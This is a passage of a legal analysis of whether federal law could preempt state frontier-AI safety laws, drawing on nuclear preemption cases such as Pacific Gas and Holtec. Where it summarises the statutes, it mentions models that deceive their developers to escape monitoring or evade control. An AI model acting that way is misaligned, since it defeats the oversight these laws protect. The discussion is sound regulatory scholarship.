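# Can catastrophic-risk safety be separated from other regulation of general-purpose AI?

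## The question and the law it arises under

Suppose a state passes a law requiring companies that train large AI models to stop those models from running large scams. The companies might have to monitor customer accounts for signs of mass deception, report any scam that gets through, and train each model to refuse to impersonate a bank. States have long prosecuted fraud, so the law could be read as another fraud statute. It could also be read as AI safety law, because it governs how a developer builds and guards a model, and a model that can defraud thousands of people without human help is one of the dangers legislators have in mind when they write about catastrophic risk.

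Classifying an AI law as catastrophic-risk regulation or something else currently matters little, because states may pass both kinds. It would matter a great deal if Congress treated AI like nuclear power. American nuclear law gives radiation safety to the federal government and leaves economics, land use and most other matters to the states. A similar division for AI would give the federal government the catastrophic risks of the most capable models and leave consumer protection, employment and ordinary crime to the states. That division depends on separability, the claim that lawmakers and judges can distinguish catastrophic-risk rules from other rules well enough to give one government authority over only the catastrophic-risk rules.

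### How federal law displaces state law

Under the Supremacy Clause of the Constitution, a valid federal law overrides a state law that conflicts with it. Preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law, happens in three ways.

In express preemption, Congress states in the statute that it displaces state law. The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 bars state laws on airline "rates, routes, or services". Courts then have to decide how much state law those words displace, which may be little. Bullock (2025), in *AI Federalism*, points out that state rules on airlines' liability for damaged luggage, airport zoning and the licensing of pilots all survived the 1978 act. Congress often adds a savings clause, which specifies the state laws that remain in force. It can also set either a federal floor, which lets states impose stricter rules, or a federal ceiling, which does not. The federal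 statute on medical devices sets a ceiling by forbidding states to impose requirements that differ from the federal ones.

Conflict preemption needs no such clause. It applies where a company cannot obey both federal and state law, for example if a federal statute required it to keep an incident report secret and a state statute required it to publish the same report. It also applies where a state law obstructs what Congress set out to achieve. Such obstruction is harder to predict than direct contradiction, because a judge must first work out what Congress was trying to do.

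Field preemption goes further, displacing state law even if it agrees with federal law in every detail. It applies where federal regulation of a subject is so pervasive that courts take it to occupy the whole subject. Radiation safety is the standard example. The occupied fields tend to be narrow. Bullock notes that courts have read the Atomic Energy Act to exclude state laws on building and operating nuclear plants, and state laws motivated by radiological concerns, while leaving many other state laws about the same plants in force. Once a court finds that a field is occupied, most of the argument is therefore about which state laws fall within it.

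The Constitution also limits how Congress may write a preemption provision. In *Murphy v. National Collegiate Athletic Association* (2018), the Supreme Court struck down a 1992 statute that made it unlawful for states to authorize betting on sports. New Jersey had tried to repeal parts of its ban on such betting, and sports leagues had sued to stop it. The Court held that Congress may regulate people and companies but may not order state legislatures to pass laws or to refrain from passing them. A preemption provision must therefore rest on a power that the Constitution gives Congress, and it must be best read as regulating private actors.

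Under the test, a law's substance matters more than its wording. The Airline Deregulation Act is worded as a prohibition on the states, but the Court in *Murphy* treated it as valid because it in effect gives airlines a federal right to set fares and routes free of state control. Congress could do the same for AI by placing federal safety duties on developers and displacing the state versions, or by granting developers a right to be free of certain state duties. It could not simply tell the California legislature to stop writing AI bills. *Murphy* therefore limits how Congress drafts a preemption law more than how much state law it can displace.

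### Why one model serves many uses

General-purpose AI makes the drafting difficult. Developers train a general-purpose model on broad data, and people can then adapt it to many tasks. Training adjusts a very large number of numerical parameters, called weights, until the model produces useful text, code or images, but it does not sort the resulting skills by legal category. A model that can write a persuasive letter to a bank's customers can write it for the bank or for someone posing as the bank. Skill at finding flaws in software is as useful to an intruder as to the engineer who repairs them.

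The company that trains a model (the developer) is often not the company that puts it to use (the deployer). One model may be used in a shopping assistant, a hiring tool and a medical record system, each run by a different firm under different state laws. The developer can add safeguards, which are measures that make the model less likely to cause or assist harm, such as training it to refuse some requests, filtering its outputs, or checking who holds an account. Safeguards that the developer trains into the model are present wherever the model is used. If a state addresses a rule about one use to the developer, that rule can therefore end up applying to the model everywhere.

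### What the states have enacted

Three states have passed safety laws for frontier models. All three laws define these as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used in later fine-tuning.

California's law came first. Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on September 29, 2025, a year after he vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047. A note by the law firm Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), gives its effective date as January 1, 2026. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), has two tiers. Every frontier developer must publish a short transparency report with each new frontier model, including its intended uses and any restrictions on them. It must also report "critical safety incidents" to the state. These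 include a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury, and a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. The developer may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk or retaliate against safety staff who disclose a serious danger.

Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, counting affiliates, have heavier duties. They must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", a document describing how they test for dangerous capabilities, what mitigations they apply, how they protect unreleased model weights from theft, and how they manage risks from using their models internally. They must also summarize their risk assessments when they release a model, and send the state regular summaries of the risks from internal use. The act's civil penalties apply only to these larger developers,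 and only the state's attorney general can seek them.

Separability depends just as much on what the act leaves to the developer. The developer chooses its own thresholds and mitigations, and the state can penalize it for departing from what it published. The act prescribes no particular safeguard, so the imagined scam law would go well beyond SB 53. The two overlap, however, because SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk includes a model that commits theft by false pretense, unsupervised and on an enormous scale.

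New York followed with the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. According to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments* (2026), Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original on December 19, 2025 and an amendment on March 27, 2026 that brought it closer to California's approach. The amending bill, which the New York State Senate (2026) printed in January, replaced the original article with a new one, much of it identical to SB 53. The remaining differences mostly add to the state's powers. A new office in the Department of Financial Services administers the act, can write rules, and may consider further reporting requirements. The framework duty is also slightly firmer than California's, because the codified section, New York State Senate's *Transparency requirements* (2026), requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it handles each item, words that California's version lacks.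 The act takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the official code listing, New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026).

Illinois enacted the third of these laws when Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on July 6, 2026. Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) reports that the act takes effect on January 1, 2027, with many of its substantive duties starting in 2028. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says that the three acts share one core template and that the most notable Illinois addition is a mandatory independent audit. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a large developer to hire an outside auditor every year to examine whether it has complied with the act's framework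 and transparency requirements. Neither party may hold a financial interest in the other, and the developer must publish a redacted copy of the auditor's report.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status, December 2026 | In force since January 1, 2026 | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | Takes effect January 1, 2027; framework and audit duties start January 1, 2028 |
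| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Agency receiving reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, with the attorney general |
| Annual outside audit | No | No | Yes |
| Disclosure statement filed with the state | No | Yes, renewed every two years | Yes, renewed every year |
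| Whistleblower provisions | Yes | No | Yes |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

The legislatures anticipated a federal law when they wrote these acts. SB 53 expressly does not apply wherever federal law preempts it. All three acts let a state agency designate a federal incident-reporting rule that is at least substantially equivalent to the state's own, and a developer that follows the designated rule satisfies the corresponding state requirement. In Illinois, the federal rule must also require independent audits substantially equivalent to the state's.

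### No federal statute occupies the field

As of early December 2026, Congress has not enacted a statute that occupies the field of AI safety or one that generally displaces state AI laws, and it has not come close to doing either. In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year moratorium that, in Bullock's account, would have stopped states from enforcing virtually any law aimed at AI. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip out a later, softer version. During 2026 members turned to packages that pair preemption with federal duties. Roll Call covered a draft of one in June (*Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026), and Baeza Garcia reported on a narrower audit and transparency bill in July (*Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, 2026).

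By September, some House Democrats were asking the Speaker to delay a recess until Congress passed AI safeguards (CBS News, *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*, 2026). After the November midterm elections, Smith still treated a federal standard as something the new Congress might bring (*What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, 2026). State officials give the lack of a federal law as their reason for acting. When he signed the Illinois act, Pritzker said that Congress and the president should be passing similar legislation but had been unwilling to (Dougherty, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, 2026).

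President Donald Trump's executive order of December 2025 does not itself displace any state law, because the president cannot create preemptive law without authority from Congress or the Constitution. PYMNTS's *New York Joins California in Setting AI Regulation Benchmarks* (2026) describes the order as an attempt to wrest control of AI regulation from the states, and Hochul signed the RAISE Act little more than a week later. An executive order is an instruction to federal officials. Among other things, this one told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Federal agencies can sometimes preempt state law by regulation, but only within the powers Congress has given them. If the Justice Department sued California and won, SB 53 would fall because it violated the Constitution or an existing federal statute, and the order would only have prompted the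 lawsuit.

The question of separability is therefore mostly about a statute that Congress has yet to write. Bullock, a lawyer at the Institute for Law & AI, doubts that anyone can settle the division between federal and state authority in advance. He points to aviation, electricity, railroads, telecommunications and nuclear power, where the federal government and the states worked out their shares over decades, and Congress preempted defined categories of state law after it had decided how it wanted to regulate. He concedes that early state rules can lock a young technology into a bad path, and that this strengthens the case for moving sooner. He proposes that the scope of preemption should match the scope of the accompanying federal policy. That principle seems right, but applying it requires a way to say what the federal policy is about.

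### Three versions of separability

One way to draw the line is by hazard, meaning the harm a rule prevents. Federal law would cover mass casualties and enormous losses, and states would cover the rest. Another is by activity, meaning the conduct a rule regulates. Training, testing and securing a model might be federal matters, while states would regulate selling a product built on it or using it to screen job applicants. A third is by purpose, meaning why the state acted. Courts have sometimes considered purpose when deciding whether a state law about nuclear plants was really about radiation.

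These tests can give different results for the same law. California and Illinois have already drawn lines of this sort to limit local regulation, and they drew them differently. California's SB 53 displaces recent local rules that specifically concern frontier developers' "management of catastrophic risk", so its line depends largely on the hazard. Illinois reserves the regulation of frontier models to the state, whatever harm the regulation addresses. If Los Angeles and Chicago each passed an ordinance requiring frontier developers to block small scams, the Los Angeles ordinance would probably survive SB 53, since small scams are not a catastrophic risk, but the Chicago ordinance would probably be displaced by Illinois law.

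Bullock's suggestions for Congress also use different tests. He first proposes that a federal bill on whistleblowers and transparency might preempt only state whistleblower and transparency laws for frontier developers, which defines preemption by the activity regulated. For a broader federal framework, he suggests preempting state laws "intended to encourage the safe development of frontier AI systems", which makes purpose the test. A judge applying that test would find mixed evidence of purpose in the existing statutes. SB 53's findings, as AGORA reproduces them, mention AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control, but also consumer protection. The act's main provisions are in California's Business and Professions Code, and New York assigned RAISE to its financial regulator.

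Sorting laws by hazard and sorting them by conduct can give very different answers, as with SB 53's whistleblower chapter. The chapter belongs on the federal side if the test is hazard, because it protects disclosures about catastrophic risk. But it regulates how an employer treats its staff, so under a conduct test it looks like ordinary state employment law, and California put it in the Labor Code.

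A line by hazard would cut the imagined scam law in two, leaving the state free to act against small and middling scams but not the very largest, even though the same refusal training might prevent both. A line by activity would probably reserve the whole law for the federal government, because it governs how developers build and guard their models, though the state could still prosecute a person who used a model to steal. A line by purpose would give the state a good argument for keeping the whole law, since protecting residents from fraud is an old and ordinary reason for a state to legislate, and its lawyers would know to put that reason in the preamble.

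## How nuclear law separates radiation safety from other state concerns

Nuclear law divides federal and state authority partly by purpose. Section 274(k) of the Atomic Energy Act, which Congress added in 1959, preserves the authority of state and local agencies "to regulate activities for purposes other than protection against radiation hazards". A state that wants to regulate something at a nuclear plant therefore needs a reason other than radiation, and state legislators have long written their preambles with that in mind.

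The U.S. Supreme Court noted in *Pacific Gas & Electric v. State Energy Resources Conservation and Development Commission* (1983) that the clause only limits how courts may read section 274 and gives the states no new power. The clause matters because of the rest of the act. Until 1954 the federal government had a monopoly on nuclear technology. Congress then let private companies build and own reactors, and gave a federal commission exclusive power to license nuclear materials. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) later took over that role. But section 271 of the 1954 act preserved existing agencies' authority over the generation, sale and transmission of nuclear power.

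Congress intended the 1959 amendments to settle which responsibilities belonged to the federal commission and which to the states. The amendments let the commission agree to transfer regulation of some nuclear materials to a state, as long as the quantities were too small to sustain a chain reaction. The commission had to keep other responsibilities, including regulating the construction and operation of reactors and the disposal of any material hazardous enough to need a federal license. Heflin (2023) concludes in *State Authority to Regulate Nuclear Power*, a report for the Congressional Research Service, that the amendments left the division unclear in practice and that the courts had to work it out over the following decades.

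### California's moratorium on new plants

*Pacific Gas* was the first case in which the Supreme Court directly addressed how much state law the act displaces, and it concerned nuclear waste. Operators must periodically remove spent fuel from a reactor, and the fuel stays radioactive for thousands of years. The industry had expected to reprocess the fuel, so plants had only small pools for short-term storage. Reprocessing did not develop as expected, and the pools began to fill. By the early 1980s the country had about 8,000 metric tons of spent fuel and no permanent place to put it.

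In 1976 California barred its energy commission from certifying new nuclear plants until the commission found that the federal government had approved a demonstrated way to dispose of high-level waste permanently. Two utilities sued, arguing that the moratorium was safety regulation and that the Atomic Energy Act reserved such regulation to the federal government.

The Court agreed with the utilities that federal law occupies the field of nuclear safety, but it upheld California's statute. It held that Congress had given the federal government "complete control of the safety and 'nuclear' aspects" of generating power, while states kept their traditional authority over whether the power was needed, what kind of plant to license, land use and rates. A moratorium grounded in safety would fall within the federal field, so the case depended on whether California had some other reason for its moratorium.

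California's reason was cost. A legislative committee had reported that the disposal problem was "largely economic or the result of poor planning". Without a permanent disposal method, spent-fuel pools might fill and force reactors to shut down, which made a new plant a risky investment for the utility and its customers. The state also pointed out that the statute required only that a federally approved method exist, and did not let California judge whether that method was safe.

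The utilities had decent evidence that the moratorium was about safety rather than economics. The legislature had passed it as an alternative to Proposition 15, a ballot initiative that would have barred new plants because of the threat to California's land and people. Companion provisions mentioned public health and safety. California also already had a utilities commission that could reject uneconomic plants case by case. The justices answered that the companion provisions were not before them, that voters had rejected Proposition 15, and that a state may make a single economic judgment about all plants.

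They also gave two reasons for not looking further into California's true motive. First, legislators vote for the same bill for different reasons, so a court can rarely find a single motive. Second, the search would have been pointless, because a state that wanted to stop nuclear construction could refuse each plant a certificate on economic grounds. They left it to Congress to take that power away if states were misusing it.

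This reasoning would strike down a moratorium if the legislature was worried about meltdowns but uphold the same moratorium if it was worried about electricity bills. Justice Harry Blackmun, joined by Justice John Paul Stevens, agreed with the result but disagreed that a moratorium's validity should depend on the legislature's motive. In his view, Congress had given the federal government exclusive control only over how to build and run a plant safely. A state could still decide whether to have a plant at all, for any reason, including fear of a nuclear catastrophe. He pointed out that the NRC evaluates the dangers of a nuclear plant but does not compare them with the risks and costs of coal or gas. If states could not consider those dangers, no public body would make that comparison.

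Blackmun's version would have been easier to apply, because a judge would not have to ask why a legislature acted. But it would have left the federal government much less authority, since a state could have kept the industry out altogether. The majority's version protects the federal judgment that nuclear power is safe enough to use, though a state can get around it by giving a plausible reason other than safety.

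### State laws that affect safety without aiming at it

Courts could not decide every case by a law's purpose alone, because a law can interfere with radiation safety unintentionally. *Pacific Gas* had already limited the economic rationale by barring states from regulating the construction or operation of a plant, even for reasons unrelated to safety. The U.S. Supreme Court turned that limit into a general test in *English v. General Electric Co.* (1990).

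Vera English, a laboratory technician at a General Electric nuclear fuel plant in North Carolina, complained to the company and to the NRC that coworkers were not cleaning up radioactive spills. When the company did nothing, she left a contaminated table as she had found it, marked the spots with red tape, and showed them to her supervisor a few days later. General Electric charged her with failing to clean up contamination and later dismissed her. She sued under state law for intentional infliction of emotional distress, alleging among other things that the company had removed her from the laboratory under guard and isolated her from coworkers.

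The Court rejected the rules proposed by both sides. The company argued that a federal statute protecting nuclear whistleblowers was part of the federal safety field, so it preempted state remedies for the same conduct. Blackmun, writing for a unanimous Court, replied that this reasoning would displace even state criminal law if an employer hired thugs to beat up a whistleblower. English argued that state law survives whenever it has a purpose other than safety. The Court held that even a law with another purpose falls within the field if it has "some direct and substantial effect" on the decisions that builders and operators make about radiological safety levels.

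Minimum wage and child labor laws do not come close to meeting that test, although they affect a plant's budget and so, remotely, what it can spend on safety. English's claim came closer to meeting it. If retaliation became more expensive, an employer might respond to complaints by changing its safety practices. The Court thought that effect was neither direct nor substantial enough, and her suit went ahead.

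The Court relied heavily on *Silkwood v. Kerr-McGee* (1984), which is hard to reconcile with a strict effect test. In that case, it had allowed a state-law claim for punitive damages after plutonium from a licensed plant contaminated a worker. Such damages obviously affect how companies handle plutonium. But when Congress legislated on nuclear accidents, it had assumed that injured people could still sue under state tort law, and the Court accepted the tension. As a result, a state jury may punish a company that met the federal radiation standard, even though the state's legislature may not set a standard of its own.

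The effect test has also displaced some ordinary state law. Federal district judge Karas (2025) collected several examples in *Holtec International v. The State of New York*. In one, a glider pilot flew near a nuclear plant, was arrested after the plant called the police, and sued the plant for negligent reporting. An appeals court held that federal law barred the claim because liability would affect how plants respond to security threats. In another, a Minnesota worker sued for disability discrimination after a plant treated him as an alcoholic. NRC rules required the plant to make sure that people with unescorted access were trustworthy, and the court held that the state claim would have forced the plant to choose between liability and letting him in. State disability law still applies at nuclear plants except where it would affect a decision of this kind, but the exception does not appear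 in the text of the disability statute.

### Why the line was workable

Even so, most state law applies at nuclear plants without dispute. Some features of the industry helped, and AI may well lack them.

Radiation is a physically distinct hazard. It comes from materials that federal law defines and nobody may possess without authorization, and engineers can measure a person's dose. A judge deciding whether a state rule concerns radiation therefore usually has something physical to look for. A fire code, for example, does not become a radiation rule just because it applies to a building that contains a reactor.

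The dangerous activity also happens at licensed sites, each run by an identifiable operator whose safety analysis the NRC has reviewed. The *English* test concerns "the decisions made by those who build or operate nuclear facilities", and at a power plant it is fairly easy to tell who those people are and which decisions the NRC supervises. But nuclear materials also travel, and the waste cases show that radiation safety is then harder to separate from other state concerns.

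Finally, a nuclear power plant has one main product, electricity, which had economic regulators before nuclear power existed. Many states had given commissions power over electric utilities by 1920, and by the time of *Pacific Gas* every state had a body responsible for adequate service at reasonable rates. The NRC judges whether a plant is safe, not whether it is worth the money. In 1982 it repealed its rules on the financial qualifications of utilities seeking to build plants. The U.S. Supreme Court found it almost inconceivable that Congress had meant to leave the economic questions without a regulator. The states therefore already had agencies, procedures and decades of practice for deciding those questions.

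These features help most when a state regulates the electricity business. They help much less with waste, which earns nothing, costs a great deal and stays dangerous after the plant has closed. *Pacific Gas* described waste as both a safety problem and an economic one, and the two are closely connected, since spent fuel is expensive to store largely because it is dangerous. California could separate the cost from the danger only because its statute left judgments about the danger entirely to the federal government. Other states later tried to go further.

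### Utah and the spent fuel

In 1997 a group of utilities called Private Fuel Storage leased land from the Skull Valley Band of Goshute Indians, about fifty miles from Salt Lake City, to store spent fuel from reactors elsewhere. It applied to the NRC for a license. Between 1998 and 2001 Utah passed a series of laws to stop the project or make it very expensive, and the utilities and the tribe sued. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Tenth Circuit described the laws in detail in *Skull Valley Band of Goshute Indians v. Nielson* (2004).

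Some of these laws plainly concerned radiation. Utah created its own licensing system, which required applicants to submit a radiation safety program and show that the facility would not increase illness or death. Applicants also had to pay a $5 million application fee and post a cash bond of at least $2 billion.

Other provisions used powers that states and counties exercise every day. A county had to either ban spent fuel or adopt a land use plan that addressed the fuel's effects on health. The state barred counties from providing a storage site with fire protection, police, water, electricity or garbage collection. It took control of the only road to the site and made disputed railroad crossings subject to approval by the governor and legislature. It also removed limited liability for owners of spent fuel storage companies, so shareholders could be personally liable for the companies'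 debts.

Utah argued that the county provisions concerned areas that states had always governed. The Tenth Circuit agreed but held that a state cannot use its power over policing or garbage collection to regulate radiological hazards. Utah had withdrawn services from only one industry, and for safety reasons, so the utilities did not have to prove how much a private fire brigade would cost. Unlike California, Utah offered no evidence of a reason other than safety for letting counties ban the fuel.

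Utah had a better argument for its financial provisions, but lost on those as well. One required the operator to pay the state at least 75 percent of the accident costs that the operator's insurance might not cover. Utah said this filled a gap in the federal compensation scheme for nuclear accidents, in the spirit of *Silkwood*. The court assumed in Utah's favor that the provision concerned compensation, but still found a conflict because an NRC licensing board had been reviewing the operator's insurance. The provision on shareholders failed for a similar reason, since it upset the balance Congress had tried to strike between attracting private capital and compensating victims. Utah's lawyers also conceded that the legislature had acted because it feared "risks of an almost unfathomable magnitude".

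Two provisions survived, one on drug and alcohol testing for employees and one on water rights. The plaintiffs had challenged them only as burdens on interstate commerce, so their survival is weak evidence of where nuclear law separates radiation safety from other state concerns.

The decision also assumed that the NRC could license private storage away from a reactor. The Tenth Circuit adopted another appeals court's ruling that the agency had this authority. The Supreme Court has since had a chance to decide the question but did not, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Beyond Nuclear brings interim storage case back to Supreme Court* (2025).

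### New York and the Hudson

New York was more careful about its reasons. The Indian Point plant, on the Hudson River north of New York City, shut its last reactor in 2021. Holtec, the company dismantling it, planned to release treated water into the river. The water contained tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen that no practical treatment removes. The plant had discharged millions of gallons of such water while running, and the estimated dose from its liquid releases was about a thousandth of the 25-millirem federal safety limit.

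State senator Peter Harckham introduced a bill in February 2023 under the heading "Prohibition against radiological pollution". His supporting memorandum mentioned a possible health risk as well as property values. In May he and a colleague in the Assembly introduced a new bill, which became law in August. The law banned discharging any radiological substance into the Hudson while decommissioning a nuclear plant, and its findings mentioned only economic harm, such as damage to real estate values. Harckham told the Senate that the bill was about the economic effects communities feared, not health. Holtec sued in April 2024.

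By then the Supreme Court had upheld Virginia's ban on uranium mining in *Virginia Uranium v. Warren* (2019), where Justice Neil Gorsuch's lead opinion warned judges against searching for legislators' hidden motives. The decision had no majority opinion, and Karas read it narrowly. He held that a court may still examine a state's purpose when it regulates an activity that the Atomic Energy Act reserves to the NRC.

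Disposing of the tritiated water was such an activity, so Karas looked at the law's purpose, and New York passed this step in what he called "a close call". Holtec's best argument was that the economic harm came entirely from fear of radiation, since house prices would fall because buyers would think the river was contaminated. The sponsors had more or less said so. Karas did not think this made the law's purpose any less economic. He also declined to infer anything from the first bill, much as the *Pacific Gas* Court had declined to infer anything from Proposition 15. He contrasted the New York debate with one in Vermont, where legislators had been recorded saying things like "let's find another word for safety" and a federal appeals court had struck down the resulting legislation.

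On September 24, 2025, Karas held that federal law preempted New York's ban because of its effect. The ban ruled out a disposal method that federal regulators accept, so Holtec would have to choose another, such as mixing the water with clay and sending it away by truck or train, storing it in vented tanks, or letting it evaporate. New York replied that every alternative was safe and that the radiation involved was trivial. Karas answered that the *English* test is whether a state law affects decisions about radiological safety, which a law can do without making anyone less safe.

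IGoldberg (2025), in *NY Appeals Ruling That Nuke Discharge Law Is Preempted*, reported the state's appeal the following month.

The Second Circuit had still not decided the Holtec case in June 2026 (Averbach, 2026, *Why Nuclear Licensees Must Watch 2nd Circ.'s Holtec Review*). The owner of the closed Pilgrim plant in Massachusetts has had less success, losing an appeal seeking to release radioactive wastewater into Cape Cod Bay (Barnes, September 2026, *Pilgrim nuclear plant loses appeal on releasing radioactive water*).

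New York has a reasonable argument on appeal. A state law that regulates disposal will almost always affect disposal decisions, so a legitimate purpose would rarely save it under Karas's reading. Section 274(k) preserves state authority to regulate for purposes other than protection against radiation hazards, and it contains no exception for laws with large effects. Holtec can answer that the clause limits only how section 274 is read, and that *Pacific Gas* itself barred states from regulating plant operation, whatever their reasons. I think Holtec's answer fits the precedents better, though it leaves the clause with little effect on state laws about radioactive material.

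### Waste with two regulators

Some waste, such as a contaminated solvent, is both radioactive and chemically toxic. Congress divided authority over this mixed waste. The Atomic Energy Act governs the radioactive part, and the federal hazardous waste statute governs the chemical part, usually through a state agency that the Environmental Protection Agency has authorized.

The legal division is clear, but the solvent and the radioactive material are in the same drum, so a state rule about how long the drum may stay in storage, or whether a site may accept more drums, applies to both. Washington State ran into this problem with a law covering hazardous and radioactive materials at a federal Department of Energy site. As Karas recounts, a trial court found eight ways the law might directly and substantially affect the department's decisions. The court added that making the department guess how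 the state would apply the law was enough to affect those decisions. In 2008 an appeals court agreed that federal law preempted the state law, because the state law interfered with the management of nuclear waste nationwide.

Kentucky lost a similar, smaller dispute. Its regulators had issued a landfill permit with conditions on radioactive waste, and an appeals court held that federal law preempted those conditions. The state's ordinary authority over landfill permits did not extend to everything in the landfill. The Tenth Circuit cited this ruling against Utah.

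### How clean the line is

Radiation safety is easy to separate from wages, electricity rates and the need for new plants, but much harder to separate from state concerns that involve radioactive material. In these cases a state could refuse new plants for economic reasons, but it could not tell a license holder what to do with radioactive material, even if its reasons were also economic. Damages are a large exception, and Congress has made others. Since 1977 it has let states regulate radioactive air pollution from nuclear plants. New York therefore has some authority over tritium that evaporates into the air, although the court in Karas held that the state could not keep the same tritium out of the river.

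The line in nuclear law thus depends less on the kind of harm than it first appears to. New York's law addressed a fall in house prices along the Hudson, which is a different harm from a dose of radiation. The law failed because preventing that harm meant overriding a decision that federal law assigns to the NRC and the companies it licenses. The nuclear cases therefore support a modest version of separability. Congress can give one government the final say over a defined set of decisions, but state laws with ordinary purposes will continue to conflict with those decisions, and courts will have to resolve the conflicts case by case, as they still do more than sixty years after Congress tried to clarify the matter.

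## What counts as catastrophic risk in AI statutes

Nuclear law could reserve radiation safety for the federal government partly because judges and engineers already knew what radiation was. A federal AI statute would need a term that marks the federal government's area as clearly. Legislators have mostly settled on "catastrophic risk", and four texts define it in nearly the same words: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, the Illinois act, and the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in July.

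In AGORA's copy of SB 53, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on a frontier model, or its use of one, will "materially contribute" to a very large harm. The harm must be death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in lost or damaged property. It must arise from a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
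- acts without meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision, in a way that is a cyberattack or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The New York State Senate and the Illinois General Assembly copied this wording almost exactly, including the phrase that counts "theft by false pretense" as theft. The definition therefore covers large frauds committed without human supervision.

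The definition describes a risk rather than an event. A developer may manage such a risk for years without any harm occurring, and most duties in the state acts apply during that time.

### The size of the harm

The four texts require more than 50 victims, so exactly 50 would not meet the casualty threshold. The casualty and property thresholds are separate alternatives, so an incident that killed 40 people and destroyed $900 million of property would meet neither. Deaths and serious injuries seem to count together, although none of the texts defines a serious injury.

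Property includes intangible property, which presumably covers money in a bank account. California, New York and the FRONTIER Act exclude any fall in the value of shares, so a $5 billion drop in a company's market value after a hack would not by itself qualify. The texts do not make clear whether lost profits and medical bills count as damage to property or loss of it.

The figures changed as legislators negotiated. A California State Assembly analysis from earlier in 2025 described SB 53's threshold as more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The final text cut the casualty figure to 50, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a 2026 comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS. The same comparison lists a damage figure of $500 million for the vetoed SB 1047. A rival Illinois bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, set its threshold at 100 or more deaths or serious injuries.

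Fifty casualties is a defensible size for a catastrophe, though the exact cutoff is arbitrary. In *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) define an AI catastrophe as one that causes at least dozens of casualties or billions of dollars in damage. They consider this definition consistent with both SB 53 and the most severe tier of China's relief plan for natural disasters.

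The single-incident rule has a clearer rationale. Without it, petty fraud could count as a catastrophic risk if a model with many millions of users contributed to a billion dollars of it over a few years. The rule also excludes disasters that build up slowly. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* pointed out that Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan left the rule out of the Great American AI Act, the discussion draft they released in June 2026. The July bill includes it.

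### What the model has to do

The three routes treat human involvement differently. The weapons route can apply even when a human is in full control, as when a terrorist asks a model for help with a pathogen. The crime route applies only when nobody is meaningfully overseeing the model. Escape from control counts even if no crime occurs, as long as enough harm follows.

The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, adds "cyber weapon" to the list of weapons without defining the term. Its definition of catastrophic risk might therefore cover a model that helps a human hacker write destructive software, which the state acts generally exclude because the hacker is supervising the model.

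The federal bill also replaces the state test of "expert-level" assistance with assistance that is "not publicly available", which makes scarcity the test instead of quality. Mediocre help could therefore count under the bill if nobody else offers it. If a free model already gives the public excellent help, that help might not count, although another part of the bill suggests it would.

That other part is an exclusion, found in all four texts, for risks from information that is publicly accessible in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model (the statutes' term for a general-purpose model). The comparison is with sources such as libraries and search engines, so under the state acts a developer cannot rely on the exclusion by showing that a competitor's chatbot provides the same information.

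The texts also exclude lawful federal government activity, and harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. A later California State Assembly analysis shows that amendments added several of SB 53's exclusions. The same amendments folded a separate definition of "dangerous capabilities" into the definition of catastrophic risk. This simplified the bill, but a tester can look for a capability directly, whereas assessing a catastrophic risk also requires forecasting how much harm would follow.

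### Which models and developers are covered

To count, a risk of the required size and type must also come from a covered developer and, in most provisions, from a frontier model. Fine-tuning counts toward the threshold of 10^26 operations that defines a frontier model, so a developer can turn an older model into a frontier model by continuing to train it.

The federal bill keeps that threshold but replaces the states' single $500 million revenue test with two tiers based on revenue and AI development spending over the previous 36 months. A large developer has more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending. A very large developer has more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending. Counting spending helps the bill cover companies that train expensive models but have hardly begun to sell them.

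Training compute is a convenient measure, but it is only a proxy for danger. When Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he warned that smaller, specialized models might be at least as dangerous as the large ones it covered. SB 53 has the same gap, and the legislature conceded in its findings that models from smaller companies may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require another law. Under the FRONTIER Act, a new official in the Commerce Department could raise the compute and financial thresholds by regulation but could not lower them. If developers learned to build dangerous models with less compute, Congress would have to amend the statute to cover them.

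California also uses two versions of the definition. The version in its whistleblower chapter covers catastrophic risks from any foundation model that a frontier developer makes, including models below the computing threshold. An employee who reports that a small model could help someone build a biological weapon may therefore be disclosing a catastrophic risk under the Labor Code, even though the developer has no duty to address that model in its published framework.

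### Incidents that developers must report

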